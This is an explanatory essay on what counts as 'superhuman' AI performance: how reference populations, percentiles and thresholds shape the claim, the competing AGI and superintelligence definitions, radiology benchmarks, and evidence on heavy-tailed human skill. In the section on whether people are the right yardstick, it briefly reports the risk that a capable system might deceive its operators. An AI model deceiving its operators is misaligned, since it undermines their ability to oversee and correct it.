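# What counts as superhuman when human skill distributions are heavy-tailed

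## What a claim of superhuman performance compares

In artificial intelligence (AI), "superhuman" describes a system that does some task better than people do. Like "human-level" and "expert-level", the word rates a machine's performance relative to the range of human performance. The model case is chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Today's chess programs beat every human player, so it doesn't matter which humans they are compared with.

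Most tasks have no world champion, and for those tasks people use "superhuman" more loosely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a paper on how researchers test AI systems, calls superhuman performance "a vague term". One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, a newsletter essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, settles on "better than most humans, or even most experts". One of its examples is a finding that GPT-4 helped people rethink a difficult emotional situation better than 85% of humans did. Beating most experts can be much harder than beating most humans, and a system that does both could still lose to the best human at the task.

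Anyone who claims that a system is superhuman has chosen a measure of performance, such as games won or correct diagnoses, and a reference population, the people the system is compared with. They have also chosen the point in that population that the system must pass, such as the average member, the top tenth or the single best person. They may not state these choices, but changing any of them can change whether the same system counts as superhuman. AI now outperforms every human at some tasks and still trails specialists at others, so many claims depend on the definition.

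### Three radiologists out of four

Suppose a system reads chest X-rays better than three of the four radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) in a test. Whether it counts as superhuman depends on who it is compared with. It beats over 99% of all people, because far fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist and hardly anyone else can read an X-ray. Going by the four in the test, it beats about 75% of radiologists, but it does not beat the best of those four.

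The 99% figure is the least informative, though it sounds the most impressive. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a radiologist and that nobody else can do the task. A system that lost to every radiologist would still beat 99.99% of people, and one that beat three quarters of radiologists would beat 99.9975%. The whole range of professional skill falls within the top 0.01% of the population.

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia and tested it on 420 X-rays. Four radiologists at Stanford University, with 4 to 28 years of experience, labelled the same images. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a reader catches with the share of the reader's alarms that are right. CheXNet scored 0.435, and the radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442. The paper describes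 the system as working "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists" because it scored higher than the four radiologists' average of 0.387.

The scoring method narrows the claim. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each reader, human or machine, by agreement with the other four, not against an independent record of who had pneumonia. A radiologist who spotted something that everyone else missed would therefore have lost points for it. None of the readers saw the patient's history or a side view of the chest, and up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view.

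Four radiologists are also a small sample of the profession. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of scores compatible with the data) runs from 0.387 to 0.481 for CheXNet and from 0.390 to 0.492 for the best radiologist, so either could be the better reader. CheXNet's interval also overlaps with those of the other three. The data do support a lead over the radiologists' average, estimated at 0.051, but the interval for that lead, 0.005 to 0.084, only just excludes zero.

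Later radiology tests show how much the choice of population can matter. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is a set of 50 difficult cases on which every AI model at first did worse than doctors still training as radiologists. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model got 51% right, compared with 45% for the trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. The 38-point gap between the two human groups was much wider than the 15-point gap between the trainees and the best earlier model, which scored 30%.

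The same laboratory then changed the measure. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version of the test, in which 16 models and a panel of radiologists read 200 cases. The strongest models nearly matched the panel on plain accuracy, but the main score also takes stated confidence into account. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model scored 758. Whether accuracy or the main score matters more presumably depends on the use, since confident errors are easier to tolerate in a hospital where a doctor checks every finding than in one where the model works alone.

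A measure can also mislead when a test score means one thing for people and another for machines. GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* warns against concluding that it could practise law as well as a human with the same marks. In people, a good exam result tends to come with the other abilities a lawyer needs, but a machine may get the same result without them.

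### Where the human score comes from

Comparing an AI with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a sample from the reference population on the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes testing a large sample of people with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) The paper suggests a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

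Others might prefer to compare AI with all of humanity. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls the whole world population an ideal target but notes that it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI may reach "human-level" more easily against everyone than against a sample of healthy, educated people.

Practice is much less rigorous than either proposal. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for AI models that handle both images and text. Only 49 give a human baseline, and only one states a time limit for the human participants.

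A published baseline can still be a poor one. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examines SuperGLUE, a benchmark of ten language tasks on which the best systems of the day outscored humans on six. On one task, people had answered 100 questions, about 3% of the number given to the systems. On another, the human score came from online workers who earned $3.60 an hour, and the low pay may have affected their performance. For several tasks, the human score came from the majority vote of five such workers. The paper contrasts this with Deep Blue, which had to beat the best human player. Either comparison could have led to a headline that a machine had outperformed humans.

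### Order and distance

A percentile is the usual way to compare a machine with a human baseline. It is the percentage of the reference population that scores below a given score, so a system at the 90th percentile outscores 90 of every 100 people in the group. A percentile has meaning only relative to a particular group. For example, College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* gives each score on the SAT, a US university admissions test, two percentiles, both correct. One compares the score with those of all US students in the same grade, including those who would not normally sit the test, and the other with those of recent graduates who did sit it. College Board also counts ties, so its percentiles give the percentage of students with an equal or lower score.

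Percentiles are also ordinal, as UCLA's *How should I analyze percentile rank data?* points out, so they record order but not distance. CheXNet lost to the best radiologist by only 0.007. If that radiologist had scored 0.9, CheXNet would still have ranked second, and it would still have been true that "it beats three radiologists out of four."

How much this loses depends on the distribution of scores across the group. Height is the standard example of a narrow spread. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists the tallest and shortest men on record at 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. Heights roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most people are near the average, and the numbers fall so fast on either side that a two-metre man is unusual and no man is three metres tall. For comparison, Newman puts the ratio between the largest and smallest American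 towns at 150,000 or more.

Incomes are distributed more like town sizes than like heights. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) gives incomes and town sizes as examples of data that an average and a typical deviation from it describe poorly. Two other distribution shapes describe such data better.

One is the lognormal distribution, which tends to appear when many independent influences multiply rather than add. *Zipf's Law from Scale-free Geometry* (2015) gives the reasoning for cities: if a city's percentage growth does not depend on its size, city populations drift towards a lognormal. Pay would also drift towards a lognormal if everyone's raises were random percentages. A 10% raise adds $2,000 to a $20,000 salary and $20,000 to a $200,000 salary, so the same luck widens the dollar gap between them. The distribution is called lognormal because the logarithms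 of its values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, since taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition.

The other is the power law, or Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found it in the incomes of the richest part of the population. Under a power law, the same fraction of people remains each time you double the income threshold. If a quarter of the people who earn over $1 million a year also earn over $2 million, then a quarter of those earn over $4 million, and a quarter of those earn over $8 million. On a bell curve, each doubling would leave a far smaller fraction than the last, and after a few doublings nobody would be left.

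Lognormal and power-law distributions are both heavy-tailed in the broad sense that very high values occur much more often than a bell curve would allow. The shape of a distribution affects how far apart people of neighbouring ranks can be. If 100 people are ranked by height and then by income, whoever comes second in either ranking is ahead of 98 others, and so at the 98th percentile. The tallest person might be only three centimetres taller than the second tallest, while the highest earner might make five or even fifty times as much as the second highest.

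Any report that an AI system has outperformed some percentage of people therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the percentile indicates a level of capability if the few people above it are far better than everyone below. That depends on whether the skill is distributed like height or like income, which has to be established from evidence. The second is which group of people the system was compared with.

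Burnell and colleagues propose a scheme that compares a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. At one radiologist per 10,000 people, for example, a sample of 1,000 adults would most likely contain none. They also mention a stricter test, that the system match the best scorer in the sample, but note that a maximum rests on one person and that it is hard to put a margin of error on it.

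## Definitions of superhuman now in use

Researchers define superhuman AI in four main ways. A rank definition requires a system to perform above a stated percentile of people. A best-human definition requires it to outperform every human, and a margin definition requires it to beat the best human by a stated amount. A collective definition sets the bar at the performance of large groups of experts working together.

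Most of these researchers wanted to define AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly a system far better than people at almost everything. Their definitions therefore specify both how well the system must do a task and how many tasks it must do that well. The four kinds of definition differ on the first requirement, which also applies to a system with a single skill.

### Passing a percentage of people

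*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a scale that later Google DeepMind papers draw on. Level 0 is software without AI, and the other five levels compare a system with people.

| Level | Wording | Examples with a narrow skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" | simple rule-based systems |
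| 2. Competent | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults" | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | "at least 99th percentile of skilled adults" | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | "outperforms 100% of humans" | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The 2023 version of "Levels of AGI" called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and a later revision renamed it. To earn a level as a general system, an AI must reach it on most cognitive tasks. The paper doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as most, except that it will probably be very high but below 100%.

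"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, which for writing in English means people who are literate and fluent in English. Under this rule, beating non-radiologists in the X-ray example doesn't count, but the rule sets no minimum for how skilled the adults must be. An "Expert" writer of English has to beat 90% of fluent, literate adults, most of whom do not write for a living, and many professional writers could presumably do the same.

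Morris and colleagues do not always follow the rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it makes better images "than most people are able to draw". Most people can't draw well, so this is a comparison with the general public rather than with skilled adults. They also, oddly, place Deep Blue at the 99th-percentile level even though it beat the world chess champion, perhaps because winning one match falls short of outperforming everyone. They call their placement of examples approximate and propose no test that would settle such cases.

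Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and forecasters held in April and May 2026, uses a more recent rank definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

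This definition is far more demanding than the 90th percentile suggests, because of the word "every". Nobody is better than 90% of lawyers and 90% of accountants, translators and chemists. A footnote in the survey article also defines the milestone a second way, as the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best human at the great majority of non-physical work tasks. The two definitions could be met many years apart, since an occupation with 50,000 members has 5,000 people in the top tenth and only one at the top.

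Definitions differ in both the percentile they use and the label they attach to it. Morris and colleagues call performance at the 90th percentile "Expert", the Forecasting Research Institute counts it towards "AGI", and OpenAI has used a 95th-percentile threshold for persuasion.

### Beating the best human, and by how much

The top level of the Morris scale is a best-human definition, which a system meets by outperforming the best person by any margin. This level compares the system with "humans", while the lower levels compare it with "skilled adults", but the change makes no difference here because the best person at a task is skilled at it. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, qualifies because it works "above the level of the world's top scientists".

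The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines separate milestones for matching the best humans and for far surpassing them. Its *AI Futures Model*, published on 31 December 2025, calls the first milestone "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI". Despite the name, a system only has to be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The second milestone, ASI, is defined by a margin. The system's lead over the best humans must be "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional", again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

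Twice a gap means little without a unit. The project spells out the arithmetic for a narrower milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, and refers back to it for ASI. First, imagine an unlimited supply of people produced in the same way as the real ones, for example by sampling from parallel Earths. Next, find the system's percentile in that imaginary population. Then look up how many standard deviations above the median (the usual unit of spread) that percentile would be on a bell curve. Writing *s* for the result, the condition is

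*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)].

The median is at zero, so the system has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. A margin defined this way is still calculated from a rank. The definition uses an unlimited population because every system that beats all living people has the same percentile among them, however large its lead. The size of the margin also depends on the choice of scale, here a bell curve.

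The "median professional" is also hypothetical. The AI Futures Project means the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally for the task. It argues that the requirement would otherwise vary with the size and competence of each profession. For a selective profession such as physics, this definition presumably raises the requirement, because the median SAT-taker, once trained, would be a weaker physicist than today's median physicist and so further from the best.

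The project was still using both milestones in August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) repeated the wording for the first and issued new forecasts for each, without redefining ASI. Spoken definitions tend to omit the number. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said superintelligence means "much better than the best humans at every cognitive task". The interview also shows why the milestones need separate names. When the host asked why *AI 2027* expected superhuman AI so soon, Lifland first had to ask whether "superhuman" meant better than the top human at every task, because the answer depended on the milestone.

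### Beating groups of experts

People do much of their hardest work in groups, including laboratories, companies and whole research fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report first published in June, uses such groups as its standard. It defines ASI as AI that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks and domains" of human activity, and presents this as the top level of the Morris scale with large groups of experts in place of individuals.

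One standard for superhuman performance is the collective, meaning the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve. The group can use its best individual or a team of any size, whichever works best. A system that beats the collective therefore also beats the best human, even at tasks like chess, where a committee might do worse than its strongest member.

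Genewein and colleagues set a concrete bar for ASI. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Fixing the date keeps the standard from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, a group of humans could, in the extreme case, match an ASI at anything by building one and giving it the problem.

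Other definitions handle tools and dates differently. The Forecasting Research Institute measures professionals by their performance in 2025. Burnell and colleagues give people and machines access to the same tools. Morris and colleagues would decide task by task. For example, they would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace. A claim that a system beats "experts" is incomplete without a date, because a chemist with a current AI model is a very different opponent from one with 2010 software.

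Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the results. They rejected it, partly because people might use AI to stay useful long after AI had passed the main test. Some writers define even AGI by the combined abilities of a group. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that AGI, as often defined, is an intelligence that "no human has" but that large collections of top experts would have if combined. It reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that.

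### Educated adults in place of skilled ones

Google DeepMind's papers do not share a reference population. Burnell and colleagues (March 2026) compare systems with adults who have at least an upper secondary education, while the Morris scale uses "adults with the relevant skill". Three researchers worked on both, but the two papers measure different things. Burnell and colleagues test faculties such as memory and attention, which nearly every adult has to some degree, so requiring "the relevant skill" would exclude almost nobody. They wanted a sample broad enough to show the range of human ability, but with the knowledge that people usually gain through schooling and adult life.

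Their method gives a separate percentile for each of the ten faculties instead of a single label. In their view, a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations.

But such a system would not resemble the median person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the actual share would be larger, but still well below half.

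*From AGI to ASI* also blurs the distinction between all humans and skilled adults. It defines AGI as roughly the median performance of today's humans and equates this with the "Competent" level of the Morris scale, which is the median of skilled adults. The two medians may be close for everyday reasoning, but they differ for reading X-rays, at which the median human has no skill.

A third approach doesn't use a distribution of human skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas worth 10% each, based on a long-established theory of human mental abilities, and tests systems on tasks such an adult could be expected to manage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.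 These percentages measure how much of the checklist a system completed, so GPT-5's score does not mean that it outperformed 57% of people.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately compare AI with one educated person rather than "a superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. They call AI that meets this standard human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much closer to the aggregate because it covers every desk job at once.

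### A system that beats 99.9% of chemists

Suppose an AI system that does only chemistry is compared with a profession of 50,000 chemists. It outperforms 99.9% of them, but the best fifty are better. The four kinds of definition, applied to chemistry alone, give these results.

| Kind of definition | What the system must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank ("Exceptional", Morris and colleagues) | beat 99% of chemists | passes |
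| Best-human ("Superhuman", Morris and colleagues) | beat every chemist | fails, by fifty people |
| Margin (AI Futures Project) | lead the best chemist by twice that chemist's lead over the median | fails by a long way |
| Collective (Genewein and colleagues) | beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years | fails by a long way |

Judged by rank, the system also meets the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for this one occupation, as long as it does well across 90% of a chemist's non-physical tasks and isn't too expensive. It is already superhuman in the looser everyday sense of "better than most experts".

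The system misses some of these definitions by much more than others. If the top fifty chemists retired tomorrow, it would meet the best-human definition without being any better at chemistry, but it would still fail the margin definition. The AI Futures Project's conversion, starting from the real median chemist, puts the system about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and the best chemist about 4.1. The bar for ASI is three times the best chemist's distance from the median, or about 12.3. Under the collective definition, the group of tens of thousands of experts could include most of the profession, including the best fifty chemists.

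Comparing the system with educated adults can make it look better or worse, depending on how the comparison is made. It would outscore nearly everyone in a sample of them at chemistry. But it would score almost nothing on the checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues, because science accounts for 2% of the total and chemistry shares that with physics and biology. One sample chemistry question asks for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and a system that could run a research programme would get no more credit for answering it than a good student would.

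The 99.9% figure also does not show how much better the fifty chemists are. If they only finish the same analyses slightly faster, a company that could not hire any of them would hardly notice. But if they make most of the field's discoveries, a system just below them could still be missing most of what people value in chemistry.

### Whether people are the right yardstick

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that comparison with humans is the wrong place to start, because evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks and blind to how narrow that set is. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. It is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better than he does, so they conclude that people in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much less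 bad. On this view, a percentile among humans shows where a system falls within a range that may be a small, low part of what is possible.

Goldfeder and colleagues also think that comparing systems with humans can misdirect research. Systems that improve by playing against themselves, or by searching through huge numbers of options, can surpass people without imitating them, so closeness to human performance may be a poor guide to progress. The comparison may also draw attention away from useful tasks that people cannot do. They would instead measure how fast a system learns new skills, though they allow that human performance can be a useful reference point early on.

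Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have rejected the premise that human intelligence is narrow. They hold that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute is mostly about the word "general". Even if people are as narrow as Goldfeder and colleagues believe, it may still be useful to know whether a machine is better than people are.

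Morris and colleagues give job losses and risk as two reasons to compare AI systems with people. They expect job losses to become a serious concern around the "Expert" level, as machines become able to replace human labour in more industries. An employer choosing between a system and a chemist needs to know how the system compares with the chemists who would take the job, which can't be worked out from the theoretical limits of chemistry or the system's learning speed. The danger that a system might deceive its operators also depends on how capable those operators are. Morris and colleagues place many of the most extreme risks at the top two levels, where an AI could outperform its operators on a broad range of tasks.

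This seems a good reply for tasks that people now do or have to supervise. It is weaker once a system has passed everyone, because the Morris scale has no higher level, so a chess program that narrowly beats Carlsen gets the same label as one that never loses to a human. The reply doesn't work at all for tasks that no person can do. Morris and colleagues mention communicating with animals as a possible example, and by their definition any system that could do it would be superhuman at it, even if it did it badly.

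Goldfeder and colleagues also use humans as the benchmark. They define their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". Anyone applying this definition to chess would still have to decide whether a system must exceed an average player or Carlsen.

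## The evidence on how unequal human performance is

Researchers have been counting people's output for a century, including scientific papers, Grammy nominations, home runs and the output of mail handlers. Where a person's total can keep growing, a few people usually account for a far larger share than a bell curve would predict, but in ordinary jobs the differences are much smaller. The main dispute is over the exact shape of the lopsided distributions, which affects how far ahead the very best, such as the top fifty chemists, should be.

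### Two early counts of scientific output

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how many authors had published one scientific paper, how many had published two, and so on. The numbers followed a power law, in which the share of people above a level *x* is proportional to *x*^−α. A smaller value of α, the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. Each time the threshold doubles, half the people remain if α is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. Sornette and Zajdenweber's *Economic returns of research* gives the exponent for Lotka's data as about 1. This implies that for every 100 authors with exactly one paper, about 25 have exactly two, 11 have three and one has ten.

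In 1957, the physicist William Shockley studied the output of 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory and found that it followed a lognormal distribution. That sample is very small for judging the tail, since the top 5% is about four people.

Lotka and Shockley both found great inequality, and the same data can look like a power law in one range but not in another. Sornette and Zajdenweber cite a count of singers by number of gold records between 1958 and 1989. Half of the singers had one, a sixth had two and a twelfth had three, which fits a power law with an exponent of 1. But among the hundred most successful performers, the exponent was about 2.7, so each doubling of the threshold left only about 15% of them. The data get steeper toward the top, as a lognormal does, while a power law keeps the same exponent throughout.

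### Why a straight line does not establish a power law

Researchers have often inferred a power law by eye, from data that form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each step along such an axis multiplies the value by ten. A power law appears as a straight line on these axes because the logarithm of *x*^−α is −α log *x*.

The trouble is that other distributions can look straight too. For a lognormal, the height of the curve *p*(*x*), which shows how common each value is, follows

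log *p*(*x*) = *c* − log *x* − (log *x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²

where *c* is a constant, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and the standard deviation of the logarithms. The squared term makes the line bend, but a large *σ* makes the bend very slight. If *σ* is 3 (in natural logarithms), the slope is −1 at the median, −1.26 at ten times the median and −1.51 at a hundred times. With the usual scatter in real data, few people would notice. If *σ* is 1, the slope goes from −1 to −3.3 to −5.6, and anyone would.

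Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a stricter test. They estimate the level above which the power law is supposed to hold, fit the exponent by maximum likelihood (choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable) and check whether rival distributions fit as well. They applied the test to 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Daniel and Todd, reports that they ruled out a power law in seven cases. In 16 of the other 17, another heavy-tailed distribution fitted about as well, so only one of the 24 data sets gave clear support for a power law.

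Curves that fit the same data equally well can differ greatly beyond the observed range, so a sample of a few thousand people provides little evidence about the best person in a million. The choice among these curves doesn't matter if people only want to describe the data they have.

Even if performance follows a power law, a small change in the exponent can greatly change the share that goes to the top performers. Daniel and Todd give the example of novelists on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, measured by how many weeks they spent on it. Two standard software packages gave tail exponents of 1.08 and 1.20, perhaps because one started the tail at five weeks and the other at six. The top 1% of these novelists account for 71% of all the weeks with the first exponent and 46% with the second.

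### The bell curve against the power law

Psychologists who study work long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, and some of their methods forced the data to fit. They had supervisors distribute their ratings along a bell curve, or advised dropping an employee with unusually high sales from the data. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged the assumption with 198 samples covering 633,263 people. It used counts of results instead of supervisors' ratings, because ratings could have been forced to fit the curve.

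| Group | People | What they counted | Samples closer to a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 490,185 | articles in their field's top five journals, 2000–2009 | 54 of 54 |
| Entertainers | 17,750 | award nominations, places on bestseller and critics' lists | 42 of 42 |
| Politicians | 42,745 | times elected or time in office | 31 of 42 |
| Athletes, successes | 25,283 | goals, wins, medals and similar | 42 of 43 |
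| Athletes, failures | 57,300 | errors, penalties and similar | 17 of 17 |

In "The Best and the Rest" (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis fitted a normal distribution and a power law to each of 198 samples. They measured the misfit of each curve with the chi-square statistic, which grows as the actual counts stray from the predicted ones. The power law fit better in 186 samples, and they concluded that individual performance "follows a Paretian (power law) distribution".

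There is strong evidence that human performance does not follow a bell curve. Among 25,006 agricultural researchers, a bell curve predicts that about 35 would be more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means ten or more articles, but 460 were. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, it predicts that five would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did. Among the 8,976 members of the US House of Representatives in its history, it predicts that at most 13 would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

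But rejecting the bell curve does not establish a power law. O'Boyle and Aguinis tested only those two shapes, and the better of two fits can still be poor. For researchers, the average misfit score was 44 trillion for the bell curve and 23,888 for the power law. A curve that matched the data would score roughly the number of categories compared, presumably a few dozen at most. Very large samples magnify small mismatches, so the power law may still be a useful approximation, but these scores are not evidence that it is the right shape.

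The samples also leave out many of the weaker performers. A researcher had to publish in a leading journal to be counted, and an actor had to be nominated for an award. For some sports, only the top players were available, such as the top 1,000 baseball pitchers. Even on a bell curve, a sample taken only from the upper end has most people near the cutoff and a few far above it. If you measured only men over 190 centimetres, most would be just over 190. This selection can't explain all of the extreme totals, but it makes some lopsidedness unavoidable.

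To check whether the pattern came from adding up whole careers across many organisations, O'Boyle and Aguinis looked at single teams in a single season. The power law still fit better in 84 of 94 comparisons for successes and 52 of 67 for failures. The tests are weak because the teams in the first set had only 9 to 30 athletes each.

### Whether the measure creates the tail

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that large departures from a bell curve often come from how researchers measure performance. They listed seven conditions that a measure must meet to support conclusions about how job performance is distributed. For example, it should cover a fixed period, compare people in similar jobs and include the full range of performers. Career totals and award nominations fail some of these conditions.

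Basketball shows how much the measure can matter. Career points in the National Basketball Association (NBA) are very unequal, and 71% of the 3,932 players counted by O'Boyle and Aguinis scored less than the average. But a career total also depends on how many minutes a player gets, and points per minute on court are not heavy-tailed, according to Beck and colleagues. Beck and colleagues also found a similarly light tail for the average time call-centre workers take to handle a call, and a bell curve for publications by industrial psychologists who work in research-oriented departments and don't yet have tenure (a permanent post).

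Part of this dispute is about what "performance" means. Beck and colleagues define it as what people do at work, while O'Boyle and Aguinis define it as the results. Both definitions are valid, but the gap between two percentiles can depend on which is used. A player at the 99th percentile for points per minute is probably not far ahead of one at the 95th, but the gap between those percentiles for career points could be large.

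The reply also has a statistical weakness. Beck and colleagues compared the bell curve only with the exponential distribution, which has a lighter tail than a power law or a lognormal. Under an exponential, each equal step up leaves the same fraction of people, so if half of the players with at least 10 goals have at least 20, then half of those have at least 30. They chose the exponential because their software, an Excel add-on that O'Boyle and Aguinis had also used, could not fit a power law to several of the data sets. They reported that the results pointed the same way when both the exponential and the power law could be fitted. Daniel and Todd do not find this reassuring, and they give little weight to the specific claims on either side.

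### Seven shapes instead of two

Aguinis himself helped revise the power-law conclusion. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions on 229 samples. The samples included most of the same kinds of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes as before, and added bank tellers, typists, call-centre employees and other workers in ordinary jobs.

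The seven candidates were the power law, the lognormal, the exponential, the normal, two flexible shapes called the Poisson and the Weibull, and a power law with an exponential cutoff, which behaves like a power law up to some level and then falls off much faster. For each sample, Joo and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of shapes to see which of the two made the data more probable. They eliminated any shape that lost a comparison by more than chance would easily explain. If several shapes survived, they first preferred the shape with fewer adjustable numbers when it was a special case of another, and then the shape that could take fewer forms.

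| Winning shape | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponential cutoff | 113 | 49% |
| Exponential | 58 | 25% |
| Lognormal | 13 | 6% |
| Normal | 11 | 5% |
| Weibull | 8 | 3% |
| Power law | 5 | 2% |
| Poisson | 0 | 0% |
| Undecided | 21 | 9% |

The pure power law had fit better than the bell curve in 186 of 198 samples, but it was the best description of only five of 229. Joo and colleagues concluded that exponential tails, the first two rows of the table, are the usual pattern, accounting for 75% of samples.

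That conclusion depends heavily on the tie-breakers. After the head-to-head comparisons alone, 59% of the samples were undecided. The final tie-breaker then settled about half of all the samples, and it always ranked the lognormal below the power law with a cutoff. In agricultural research, for example, both shapes survived the comparisons, so the rule selected the power law with a cutoff. Using this rule did improve accuracy on simulated data, where the true distribution was known. All three rules together picked the right distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the last one. But real careers may not resemble the simulations, and a preference for less flexible shapes is not evidence from the data.

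The results for researchers look quite different without the tie-breakers. The comparisons alone identified a best-fitting distribution in only 13 of the 54 scientific fields. The lognormal fit best in nine of those, including mathematics, genetics and statistics; the power law with a cutoff fit best in three; and the pure power law fit best in one, international relations. On publications, Shockley's lognormal has held up better than Lotka's power law, at least where the data are sufficient to distinguish the two.

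"Power law" is therefore too strong a description of most of this evidence, but "heavy-tailed" is accurate in its broad sense. (Mathematicians often reserve the term for tails heavier than an exponential, which would exclude some of these samples.) The difference between a power law and other heavy-tailed distributions matters most at the extreme top. A power law with an exponent of 1 or 2 implies that a big enough population will contain someone many times better than the best person seen so far. A lognormal implies smaller gaps, and a distribution with a cutoff implies even smaller ones.

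### Ordinary jobs

Performance in jobs more common than novelist or professional athlete sometimes fits a bell curve. Joo and colleagues tested eight samples of bank tellers. Four fitted a bell curve best, two fitted a Weibull distribution, which can look much like a bell curve, and the best fit for the other two was unclear. The results for call-centre employees and fundraising callers were mixed.

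The main evidence on ordinary work is an older paper, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), which pooled studies of output in jobs of different complexity. Daniel and Todd report its results as coefficients of variation, which are standard deviations divided by averages. Among job applicants, the coefficient rose with job complexity, from 0.19 for simple jobs such as mail carrier to 0.32 for medium ones such as cook and 0.48 for complex ones such as physician. The coefficient for the height of American men is 0.04, so output varies much more than height does.

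If output in the simple and medium jobs follows a bell curve, a mail carrier at the 99th percentile does about 1.4 times as much as the median one, and a cook at the 99th percentile about 1.7 times as much. Even the best mail carrier in 10,000 would do only 1.7 times as much as the median, and the best cook in 10,000 only 2.2 times as much.

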